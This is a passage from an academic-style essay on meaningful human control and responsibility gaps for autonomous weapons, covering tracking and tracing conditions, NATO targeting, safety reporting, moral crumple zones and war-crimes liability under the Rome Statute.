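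A better test would change one morally relevant fact at a time. Testers could film pairs of scenes that are identical except that the soldiers have surrendered in one and not in the other. The weapon would earn a point only if it would attack the soldiers who had not surrendered and hold its fire when they had, so a weapon that always attacked or never fired would score zero. This test comes close to Nozick's two conditionals, but it covers only the differences the testers thought to film.

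Whether a device tracks the facts can also depend on who is using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. It works well enough for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that nobody has told.

On this view, more automation can mean more control. A missile that would turn away from an ambulance responds better to its commander's reasons than an unguided shell does, even though a person aims both. People can also gain control by changing where a machine operates. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control in a lane without them. A simple automatic gun that shoots at fast incoming objects might be under control on a warship in an empty sea but not near an airport.

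### Tracing

The second condition builds on the case of the drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea or tampered with the brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

In the driver's case, the same person made the earlier decision and caused the crash. With complex machines, different people often do these two things, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an airline pilot to show how tracing can still work. Collision avoidance systems on modern airliners can steer them away from other aircraft. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system but can override it. Van den Hoven had argued in 1998 that pilots must check beforehand, or have someone check for them, that their working environment will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot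 skips the check and then finds that the system makes it impossible to avoid a collision, the pilot may be responsible for the crash.

No pilot can inspect everything, so pilots rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them did their job badly, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that its users can check it without undue difficulty.

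The tracing condition for weapons requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the weapon meets both of these requirements:

- **Technical understanding.** The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the weapon can do and what effects its use may have.
- **Moral understanding.** The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for what the weapon does, given their role.

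The same person has to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use, because neither is much use alone. An engineer who knows that the software confuses tractors with tanks, but regards its use as the army's business, has no personal stake in stopping a launch. A commander who accepts full responsibility but believes the software is reliable sees no reason to stop one. The engineer's knowledge does no good until the commander learns of it and so meets both requirements. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that tracing can prevent harm as well as assign blame.

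### Asaro, Roorda and the general's checklist

The account takes a middle position in an older dispute about when a human must decide. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is at one end of that dispute. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that nobody may let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has judged the attack to be legitimate "in each and every case". Asaro derives this duty from the human rights to life and due process, and from international humanitarian law, which Asaro reads as implicitly requiring human judgment. The objection to a human in the loop does not refute this position, because Asaro requires a considered and informed decision and would not accept a reflexive button press.

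At the other end, Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, argues that the law governs the effects of attacks and does not require the weapon itself to distinguish soldiers from civilians. People can ensure lawful effects by deciding where, when and against what to use it. NATO's procedure has six phases:

1. Analyse the commander's goals.
2. Develop, check and prioritise targets.
3. Analyse which weapons or other means would suit them.
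4. Assign those means to targets.
5. Plan and carry out the mission.
6. Assess the results.

During the fifth phase, somebody makes what Roorda calls the central decision, after which no human can influence the direct violent effects. A sniper makes it by pulling the trigger. With a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch. With a machine that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, before the machine has found one. Whoever makes the decision needs to know the situation, how it might change before the weapon strikes, how the weapon is likely to work, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If they are not convinced that the effects will be lawful, they must postpone or cancel the attack, or go back to planning and reduce the uncertainty, for instance by shrinking the area or shortening the mission.

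Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control events that are distant in time and space, so they reject Asaro's demand as a general requirement. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without making them able to. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

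1. The weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be in the area.
2. Its ability to comply with international humanitarian law in that particular place.
3. Whether the mission or the conditions may call for closer human supervision.
4. Whether the general or the staff could deactivate it immediately.
5. Whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over.
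6. How much technical, operational and legal training its operators or monitors have, if it has any.

Few generals could answer all of this from their own knowledge. The second item alone requires test results from places like the one where the weapon will be used. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, as Ukrainian officials say, the answer to the fourth was no. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point to research suggesting that people who rely on computers to make decisions can feel less responsible for the results. A commander who feels this way might also fail the moral half of the tracing condition.

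This criticism is only partly fair to Roorda, who also expects commanders to be reasonably familiar with how a weapon responds and to hold back when they are not. Roorda notes the paradox that the more sophisticated a weapon is, the less a commander may understand it, and the more tightly the commander may restrict its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worry that commanders will instead trust it too much. Neither paper has evidence of what commanders do with such weapons, so much of the disagreement is about military psychology.

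Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch approach, similar to Roorda's, that locates human control in the planning of an attack. Planning does little to control attacks on targets of opportunity, such as a truck that arrives during a mission, because planners cannot study them in advance. Informing commanders better would not solve this problem. Leaving the weapon unrestrained after launch is especially troubling when civilians are nearby. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the opposite extreme of applying a single strict protocol to every weapon and every use.

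Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are closer to Asaro in their view of the weapons of their own time. In 2018 they judged that robots could not follow the law's distinctions on a disorderly battlefield, such as the distinction between civilians and civilians who seem to have joined the fighting. A robot that initiated attacks there without supervision would therefore be outside meaningful human control. Under their theory, better weapons could later meet the standard for such control in suitable operations.

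### Two test cases

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to two cases. In one, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control. The tracing condition holds because the commander understands the weapon and is clearly culpable. They say the tracking condition holds too, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad.

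In the other case, nobody intends any wrong. The programmers know the weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept this responsibility, but poor training or inexperience leads them to overestimate the weapon. No single person meets both halves of the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap.

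The second verdict is a plausible diagnosis of what went wrong, but it may excuse people too easily. Anyone "in a position to understand" satisfies the condition. If the test results were in a report on the commanders' desks, the commanders could have understood the weapon's limits, and they are to blame for not reading it. Programmers who know of a dangerous fault and keep quiet are also at fault, whatever they feel about their role. A true gap requires that the commanders had no reasonable way to learn the limits and that the programmers had good grounds to think somebody had explained them. That can happen in a large organisation, but less often than the example suggests.

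### Whose reasons count

The first test case exposes an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A commander who attacks a village to frighten its people has a reason in the sense of a motive, but no good reason. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a 2022 argument by the philosopher Veluwenkamp that tracking must concern normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an action. Veluwenkamp points out that the theory takes its appeal from Fischer and Ravizza. Drug addicts act on motives like everyone else, but they lack the ability to act on their good reasons to stop.

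If Veluwenkamp is right, the verdict on the unlawful attack changes. The weapon does not respond to the strongest reason, that the people in its path are protected, so it fails the tracking condition and is not under meaningful human control. Yet the commander is obviously responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can avoid this result by letting the commander's bad reasons count, but then the tracking condition does not protect civilians from a malicious user.

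Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking cannot identify who is responsible if moral reasons are the same for everyone, as utilitarians believe. The reason to spare a farmer then belongs equally to the designer, the commander and the operator, so a weapon that responds to it is not responding to any one of them in particular. Veluwenkamp prefers to use the tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible and to keep tracking as a standard for how the weapon should behave.

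This seems the right way to revise the account for weapons. The criminal commander is responsible because the attack traces back to someone who understood it, and the weapon is unacceptable for that use because it does not respond to the presence of civilians. The drawback is that meaningful human control no longer coincides with responsibility, since someone can be fully to blame for a weapon that was not under such control.

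Kozlovski objects that machines should sometimes act on a person's bad reasons. If a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, planning to gamble away a child's college fund, the car should arguably obey. This is a good objection for cars, because adults may make their own mistakes, but no commander has a comparable right to make an unlawful attack.

Kozlovski's main argument, that good reasons often fail to single out one best action, is more troubling for weapons. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, yet the two are not exactly equal. A commander who weighs a military advantage against likely civilian deaths can be in the same position, because the two have no common unit, and two reasonable officers might decide differently. An autonomous weapon must also act one way or the other, so its designers have to decide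 in advance how it resolves such cases, and whoever answers for the strike needs to know what they decided. Kozlovski makes this point about a doctor who must explain why an AI system recommended one transplant patient over another. Citing a fact in the chosen patient's favour is not enough, since there were also good reasons to choose the other.

### How much is enough

No detector is perfect, so a weapon can satisfy Nozick's conditionals only to some degree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and call for a reasonable threshold that depends on what the system is for. A robot that looks after patients, for instance, should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. By the same reasoning, a weapon in a city should meet a higher standard than one at sea. They do not say how to set the threshold, so two governments could accept the theory and still disagree about which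 weapons meet it.

The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet. Suppose a tester discovers that a drone fails in cities, feels answerable for it and writes a warning, which a superior ignores. Read literally, the condition is met, because one person in the chain understands both the weapon and their own answerability. But the tester had no power to stop the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cannot have intended this, since they describe the people they have in mind as "capable and motivated to take active steps". The definition should also require that the person has the authority to restrict or withdraw the weapon.

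Critics could also object that a theory of control should not approve of a deliberate war crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that meaningful human control is necessary for a weapon to be morally acceptable but not sufficient. This is a fair answer, because the law already forbids the attack. But it means that a treaty requiring only meaningful human control, in their sense, would add nothing to existing law against commanders who commit such crimes deliberately.

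### Attempts to measure it

Most attempts to make the theory usable for engineers concern cars. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) treats tracking as a matter of degree. A system has a higher "tracking value" the better it responds to the reasons of the people who are supposed to control it.

Kozlovski describes a "proximity scale", proposed by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, that orders reasons by how closely they influence what a machine does. In a car that can drive itself, the driver's wish to steer right is close to the car's behaviour, the plan to get home is further away, and the law is further still. A simple rule would make the car follow the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver named Lucy takes manual control, which the car allows. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car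 takes control back, because her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distant aim of arriving safely. A weapon with this rule would not carry out an operator's order to fire on an ambulance.

The scale puts reasons in order but does not measure how well a machine responds to them. Kozlovski doubts that anyone could give each reason a meaningful number, and gives the example of imaginary software that calculates the ideal response to a mutiny from the soldiers' grievances, the state of the unit and the need for discipline. Many factors matter, and several responses might be defensible, but the factors cannot be added up because they have no common measure.

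A proposal by Siebert and colleagues, also in Kozlovski's review, looks more practical for weapons. Engineers already define the conditions in which a self-driving car is meant to work, and Siebert and colleagues would add explicit moral limits. Kozlovski suggests, for example, that a car might be barred from driving onto a lawn except in an emergency. For a weapon, such limits could specify the terrain, the types of target and the maximum acceptable number of civilians nearby. They would resemble the restrictions that Roorda expects planners to impose, but designers would help write them, so commanders would not have to work out the weapon's weaknesses alone. An investigator could also check fairly easily whether someone had used the weapon outside its limits.

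Tracing is harder to measure, partly because the theory is vague about what it means to understand a system. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how the system typically behaves or whether the person needs expert knowledge of how it works internally. For commanders, it should be enough to know how the weapon behaves in the conditions in which they will use it. An examiner could show them recordings of test scenes, ask them to predict what the weapon did next and count the correct answers. A similar exam could not show whether they feel answerable for the weapon, because they would all know which answer to give.

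Methods developed for cars are also limited in war. Other drivers rarely try to fool a car's sensors, but an enemy who learns that a drone looks for propane tanks can hide the real ones and put out decoys. A tracking score could be accurate one month and wrong the next, and testers would have to measure it again whenever the enemy adapted.

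## Preventing harm as well as assigning blame

Most of the dispute over responsibility gaps is about what happens after a weapon kills the wrong person, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also care about what happens before. In their view, tracing requires people in the chain who can stop the harm and want to, so it should do more than help find "someone to blame". If they are right, a responsibility gap is dangerous as well as unfair, because nobody has a personal reason to look for the fault that will later kill someone.

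The two philosophers argue for this claim about how soldiers and engineers behave but offer no data. Evidence from aviation and industrial accidents suggests that they are partly right, but also that blame can hinder prevention.

### From expecting blame to preventing harm

Suppose an officer must decide whether a brigade may use a new drone. For the officer's responsibility to save anyone, four things have to happen:

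1. The officer learns what the drone can and cannot do. This fails if the manufacturer keeps its test results secret, or if testers flew the drone over fields and the brigade fights in towns.
2. The officer expects to answer for what the drone does. This fails if the officer thinks that the engineers or a superior will have to answer instead, or that nobody will ever investigate.
3. The officer therefore asks for more tests, restricts the drone or refuses it. This fails if superiors want the drone quickly and treat doubts as obstruction.
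4. The restriction holds. This fails if the officer has no authority to impose it, or if the next commander can ignore it.

A chain like this is fragile. If each of its four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 41% of the time. A second officer who checks the drone separately would raise the chance that at least one of them succeeds to about 65%. The tracing condition, which requires at least one suitable person, therefore sets a low minimum. But adding people helps only if they check separately. If two officers each assume that the other has read the test report, they may be less reliable than one officer who knows that nobody else will read it.

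Pressure at the third step is probably the hardest to resist in a war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a warning by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, that the advantage of reacting faster than the enemy may influence how much human judgment armies consider necessary. An officer who delays a drone can immediately see soldiers having to do its work themselves, but can only suppose that the delay saves civilians.

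### Four ways for responsibility to fail

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be lacking. Three of them (culpability, moral accountability and public accountability) concern past events. The fourth, active responsibility, concerns the harm that people ought to prevent. Most of their examples are civilian, but each gap has a military counterpart.

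The culpability gap, the one Matthias and Sparrow described, arises when everyone involved has a good excuse. For example, a drone might attack a tractor because a software update changed how it interprets heat. The operator could not have known about the change, and the engineers had no recordings of tractors from that region. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on a legitimate excuse have less incentive to be careful. The remedy is to remove the excuse in advance. If an army has trained a commander properly and explained that a weapon is unpredictable, the commander can fairly take the blame for deploying it anyway and killing civilians unlawfully.

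Moral accountability means explaining one's actions to other people in everyday life, outside any official hearing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software arrived at a diagnosis. Similarly, a drone operator might be unable to tell a sergeant why a drone ignored a truck and dived at a barn. People who expect such questions tend to think harder about how their actions affect others, and this everyday check is lost when operators cannot answer them. One remedy would be for engineers and operators to review recordings of failed missions together. Software that can display its reasoning helps less than one might expect, because an explanation that specialists piece together months later does not help an operator foresee the next mistake. An explanation is also sometimes unnecessary, since an operator who knows only that a drone is unpredictable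 near barns can keep it away from farms.

A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain a decision to the bodies that oversee them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how automation moves discretion from officials who dealt with citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that may refuse to disclose how their systems work. Similarly, a minister might be unable to tell parliament why a drone treats every lorry near the front as an army lorry, because a contractor chose the setting and considers it a trade secret. Governments could insist on access to such settings when they buy the weapon, and employ people who understand them. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* suggests oversight bodies that would take responsibility for the part AI plays in decisions to go to war. A similar body for weapons would give parliament someone to summon, but the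 body would still need the contractor's information.

The active responsibility gap matters most for prevention. Some people do not recognise that they have a duty, like a technology manager who believes that limiting a product's harmful effects is somebody else's job. Others know their duty but cannot carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but use it unlawfully because they lack technical training or have not learned to resist pressure from their superiors. These soldiers need practice in using the weapon and in refusing to use it, and an army that does not punish them for refusing. A lecture on the law of war would not help them, because they already know their duty.

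Engineers can also write the duty into a system's specifications. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this. Analysts compare what the software does with the role of each person around it, identify any responsibility gap that could open between them, and write a requirement for human oversight to close it. Experts rated the resulting requirements higher on average than those from an ordinary method on six of seven quality measures. But most of the participants were students, the software was civilian, and good requirements do not show that anyone will follow them.

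The four gaps are a philosophical classification, and nobody has counted how often each one occurs. The distinction is still useful because closing one gap can leave another open. A fund that compensates every victim regardless of fault helps families but gives engineers no reason to run more tests. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that rich companies can simply pay damages, and that liability law mostly doesn't apply to risky behaviour until it causes provable harm. A manufacturer can therefore skip its tests and pay nothing if no harm results.

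### Working backwards from Zaporizhzhia

The July 2026 strike that killed three people near a gas station shows how early a death might be prevented. The table works backward from the crash. Much of it is inference, because no Russian records are public.

| Stage | What might have prevented the deaths | How much is known |
|---|---|---|
| Final approach | Nothing that a person could do | Follows from Ukrainian officials' statement that the drone had no radio link |
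| Launch | Operators refuse, or wait until fewer people are nearby | Inference: nobody knows whether they were free to do either |
| Choice of target | Commanders pick a military object away from civilians | Officials say operators programmed in the station; who ordered this is unknown |
| Testing | Testers find that the drone steers badly near buildings and restrict it to open ground | Inference from the crash: no test results are public |
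| Design | Engineers leave out propane tanks as targets, or make the drone disarm itself when it loses its way | Officials say developers trained it to recognise tanks; whether it could have disarmed itself is unknown |
| Purchase | Officials reject a weapon that nobody can call off | Inference: the reasons for buying it are unknown |

The choice of target is the most important row. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the three were running for shelter and were not the target, but that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. Leaving the gas station alone would have saved them however badly the drone flew, and deciding to do so required no knowledge of software. The testing row may be empty because this attack was itself a test. Local officials say Russia was testing its autonomous drones on gas stations.

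Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's mechanism depends on the people in the chain wanting to avoid the harm, or at least on somebody making them regret it. The people who chose the gas station may have understood the drone well and known that Ukrainians would hold them responsible, which would meet the tracing condition. But Ukrainians' blame has little effect on a Russian officer unless Russia loses the war or the officer travels abroad. Prevention depends on whether people expect to answer to someone who has power over them and cares about the victims.

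### Fear of blame and concealment

Even in a well-meaning army, the threat of blame can lead people to hide faults. A tester might approve a drone and then discover that it often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles. Reporting the fault might do 10 units of damage to the tester's career, through reprimands and lost promotion, while hiding it would do 50 if the truth came out. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the expected damage from hiding the fault is 5, and a tester who cares only about their career will keep quiet.

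Doubling every penalty raises the penalty for reporting to 20 and the expected penalty for silence to 10, so the tester still keeps quiet. Under the original penalties, the tester would do better to report if the penalty for an honest report fell below 5, or if the chance of discovery rose above one in five. The numbers are made up, but they show why making every penalty harsher need not produce more honesty. Harsher penalties might make testers more careful before they approve a drone, but afterwards they give testers more reason to hide mistakes. Discovery is especially unlikely when nobody watches a strike and the weapon destroys itself.

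Civil aviation faced this problem decades ago. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report mistakes in confidence. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The regulator usually waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but it does not waive penalties for deliberate violations or crimes.

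In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers who reported their own errors. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received about 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase must be mistakes that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, along with minor events they would not have bothered to report, since the number of errors surely did not rise that much in a year.

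It is hard to say how much the additional reports improved flight safety. Accident rates have fallen over the decades, but aircraft, radar and training have also improved. The Danish figures do show that fear of punishment can deprive an organisation of nearly all its information about its own errors. An army that wants to know how its drones fail should therefore protect the operators and testers who report failures.

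Safety reporting is harder in war than in aviation. Pilots have a strong reason to report dangers because they die in the same crashes as their passengers, while the people who launch a drone are far from the explosion. Airlines can share their reports with competitors, but an army that circulates a list of its drones' weaknesses may be helping the enemy. And a pilot usually notices a near miss, but an operator who has lost contact with a drone may never learn that it almost hit a school.

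### Moral crumple zones

People can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) stresses that this is more than scapegoating, because automated systems deflect responsibility systematically. It can happen without anyone planning it, because the operator is the person everyone can see.

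Elish's fullest example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level. Because another tank stayed full, they inferred that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

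Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error. A presidential commission also wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. Yet the pipe had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing the valves to save time and money. The control room's designers had left out the instrument that the operators needed most.

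The operators had some control over the outcome, since the accident would have been much less serious if they had left the pumps alone. Elish argues that they made a reasonable guess from misleading instruments, and that the focus on them drew attention away from everyone who had made a wrong guess likely. The commission recognized part of this and recommended more attention to how control rooms present information. Elish's article draws on a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are.

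When an autonomous strike goes wrong, the person most likely to be blamed unfairly is the operator who loaded the destination, because their name is in the log and they are junior enough to sacrifice. Punishing them would be unjust and would also do little to prevent further mistakes. The operator cannot retrain the software, and the engineers who could would learn that somebody else is punished for their mistakes. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been in a position to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber, which chose to test unfinished technology on public roads, and the state authorities, who allowed it in order to attract technology companies, also deserved some of the moral blame and owed the public an explanation.

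Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, sees the same danger in drone swarms that emergency services and armed forces supervise together with software. Unless an organisation states who answers for what, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. Operators may remain formally responsible while losing any practical chance to interrupt the swarm or disagree with it. Longo also warns that logs and reviews can demonstrate control on paper without supporting anyone's judgment, much as *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* insists that traceability is not accountability. Neither objection applies to tracing as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, because they require a person who understands the weapon, not just a record of what it did. But an army could easily buy recording equipment and claim to have met this requirement.

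Automation may also make operators feel less responsible than they are. Some support for this comes from a 2012 experiment in which Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft at different levels of automation. The more the autopilot did, the less the participants felt in control of the outcome. Feeling in control is not quite the same as feeling responsible, and the participants were not soldiers and could not have hurt anyone. Still, if the effect carries over to weapons, operators could feel too little responsibility before a strike and still be blamed too much for it afterward.

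### Missing control instead of missing blame

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think the debate has focused on the wrong problem, and they deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, and for the rest, indirect blame falls on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a dangerous machine into use.

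Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. A gap is supposed to be a case in which blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

The argument is valid, but it depends on their definition. Sparrow can instead say that a wrongful killing *ought* to leave somebody to blame, and that using a weapon that leaves nobody to blame is therefore wrong. That claim does not require blame to be fitting when no suitable person exists. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that critics are wrong to ask how much blame a human would deserve for the same act. They suggest that young children are a better comparison for machines that cannot respond to moral reasons,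 and nobody thinks something is missing when a toddler escapes blame. That is true, but people would object to an army that sent toddlers into battle, which was Sparrow's point about child soldiers.

Their positive proposal is more useful. A machine has a "control gap" if the control it actually has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, this means the machine exposes people to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if they get home safely, while a sober, careful driver who hits someone because the sun was in their eyes does not. The people who design, build and regulate machines have a duty to close such gaps, and they are to blame for leaving one open even if it never hurts anyone. An inspector could therefore act on a drone that mistakes tractors for tanks before it attacks a farmer, without having to decide who would deserve the blame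 for a death.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap. A machine could become a moral agent, which no existing weapon is. Designers could give operators meaningful human control, so that they understand the weapon well enough to step in. Engineers could add safety barriers, such as a device that disarms a drone when it leaves its assigned area. Or regulators could limit where and when the machine is used, for instance by keeping it away from towns. Limits on use look the most promising for current weapons because they still work if the software fails.

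However, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they write that a control gap will be due to a failure by the people behind the machine. If an enemy's new decoy makes a safe drone dangerous, the people behind the drone are not at fault until they have had a fair chance to find out. Veluwenkamp later replaced the responsibility gap with two narrower notions, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025).

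Their account also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society can tolerate some blameless failures of robots, as it does with bridges, if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly believe they did everything reasonable when the public would disagree. They note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on the opinion of other doctors. The problem is worse with weapons because the people who live near the target bear most of the risk and have no say in it.

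### Beyond the single strike

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks prevention should cover more than faulty strikes. In "The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI", published in *Ethics & International Affairs* in September 2026, she criticises current work on "responsible AI" for armed forces. Much of that work is about making systems comply with international humanitarian law, but Schwarz argues that lawful conduct is not always ethical. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to other people and treating everyone affected by force as a human being, not a data point. She wants people to ask whether their present actions are "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

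Active responsibility also covers a kind of harm that the tracking and tracing conditions miss. Even if every drone an army owned met both conditions and rarely hit the wrong target, the government might start wars it would otherwise have avoided, because the drones are cheap and put no soldiers at risk. Each strike could be under meaningful human control while the total number of deaths rose. No tester or operator could prevent that, so the active responsibility would lie with the legislators and ministers who decide how many drones to buy and when to use them.

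Schwarz's question is much harder to answer than an engineer's. Testers can count how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, but nobody can observe the next twenty years both with and without the drones. A government could also reply that its drones prevent violence by deterring attacks. Her question works better as one for a parliament to debate before it approves the funding than as a standard for assigning blame later.

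### Whether prevention can do without blame

If blame makes people hide their mistakes and often falls on the wrong person, an army has good reason to give it up for honest errors and concentrate on safety. An operator who reports that a drone nearly attacked an ambulance should not risk their career by doing so, and the engineers should learn about the incident the same day.

But even the aviation system relies partly on punishment. The regulator's promise to waive a penalty encourages reporting only because the regulator penalises people who do not report. An army could similarly protect people who disclose a fault promptly and punish those who conceal one or use a weapon outside its tested limits. This would make reporting a fault safer for testers than hiding it, but only if somebody outside the unit had a realistic chance of discovering the concealment.

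Blame also serves purposes that prevention cannot. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention expressing justified condemnation, reinforcing shared norms and compensating victims, which matter just as much to a bereaved family even if the next version of the drone is safer. Above all, a reporting system relies on people who regard the deaths as a failure, and a commander who considers a gas station in a city a fair target would see no mistake to report.

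## When operators and commanders can be convicted

The threat of prison might deter a commander whom a reporting system cannot reach. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty, and national courts can try them too, often under different definitions of the crimes. Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, reviewed the subject in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) and knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. Lawyers therefore have to infer from older cases what a court would do.

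### What the accused must have done

Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. The prosecutor has to prove that the accused launched or ordered an attack during an armed conflict, that civilians were its target, and that the accused had the required intent or knowledge. Article 8 also covers attacks on civilian objects, such as homes and schools, and attacks that the accused knows will do civilian harm clearly out of proportion to the military advantage.

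These crimes do not require that anyone be killed. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) contrast them with war crimes under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under the Protocol, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it kills or seriously injures someone, so the prosecutor must also prove that the attack caused the death or injury. Bo and colleagues expect this to be hard when nobody can reconstruct why the software chose its target.

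Proving causation can be difficult, but the difficulty is easy to exaggerate. If a drone flies into a bus, launching it plainly contributed to the deaths, even if the software mistook the bus for something else. Bo expects courts to ask whether the developer or user could foresee the harm, so the dispute soon shifts from causation to what they knew.

A more serious question is whether the user directed the attack at civilians at all. A captain who sends a drone to attack tanks has directed an attack at tanks, even if the drone attacks a bus instead. Paola Gaeta, another international lawyer whom Bo cites, doubts that an attack caused by a system failure always counts as the user's own act.

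The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* considers a similar case, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks instead attacks a bus full of civilians, and asks about the liability of a person who could stop the attack but does not. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a person can seemingly commit a crime by doing nothing only if the crime is defined by its result. The Rome Statute defines attacks on civilians as crimes of conduct, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone died, but it is harder to convict an operator who watched the bus on a screen and did not abort. The Protocol requires states to punish some failures to act. An operator who has no link to a drone cannot be convicted of failing to stop its attack, because the operator had no way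 to abort it.

### Why recklessness matters so much

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Lawyers distinguish several states of mind, which a captain who sends a drone to attack army trucks might have towards a civilian bus on the same road:

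- **Direct intent.** The captain wants the drone to hit the bus.
- **Indirect intent.** The captain wants to hit trucks but is virtually certain that the drone will hit the bus.
- ***Dolus eventualis*.** The captain foresees that the drone may well hit the bus and is reconciled to it. The term comes from continental European law.
- **Recklessness.** The captain foresees the danger and takes an unjustifiable risk, perhaps hoping that nothing will happen.
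- **Negligence.** The captain does not foresee the danger but ought to have done.

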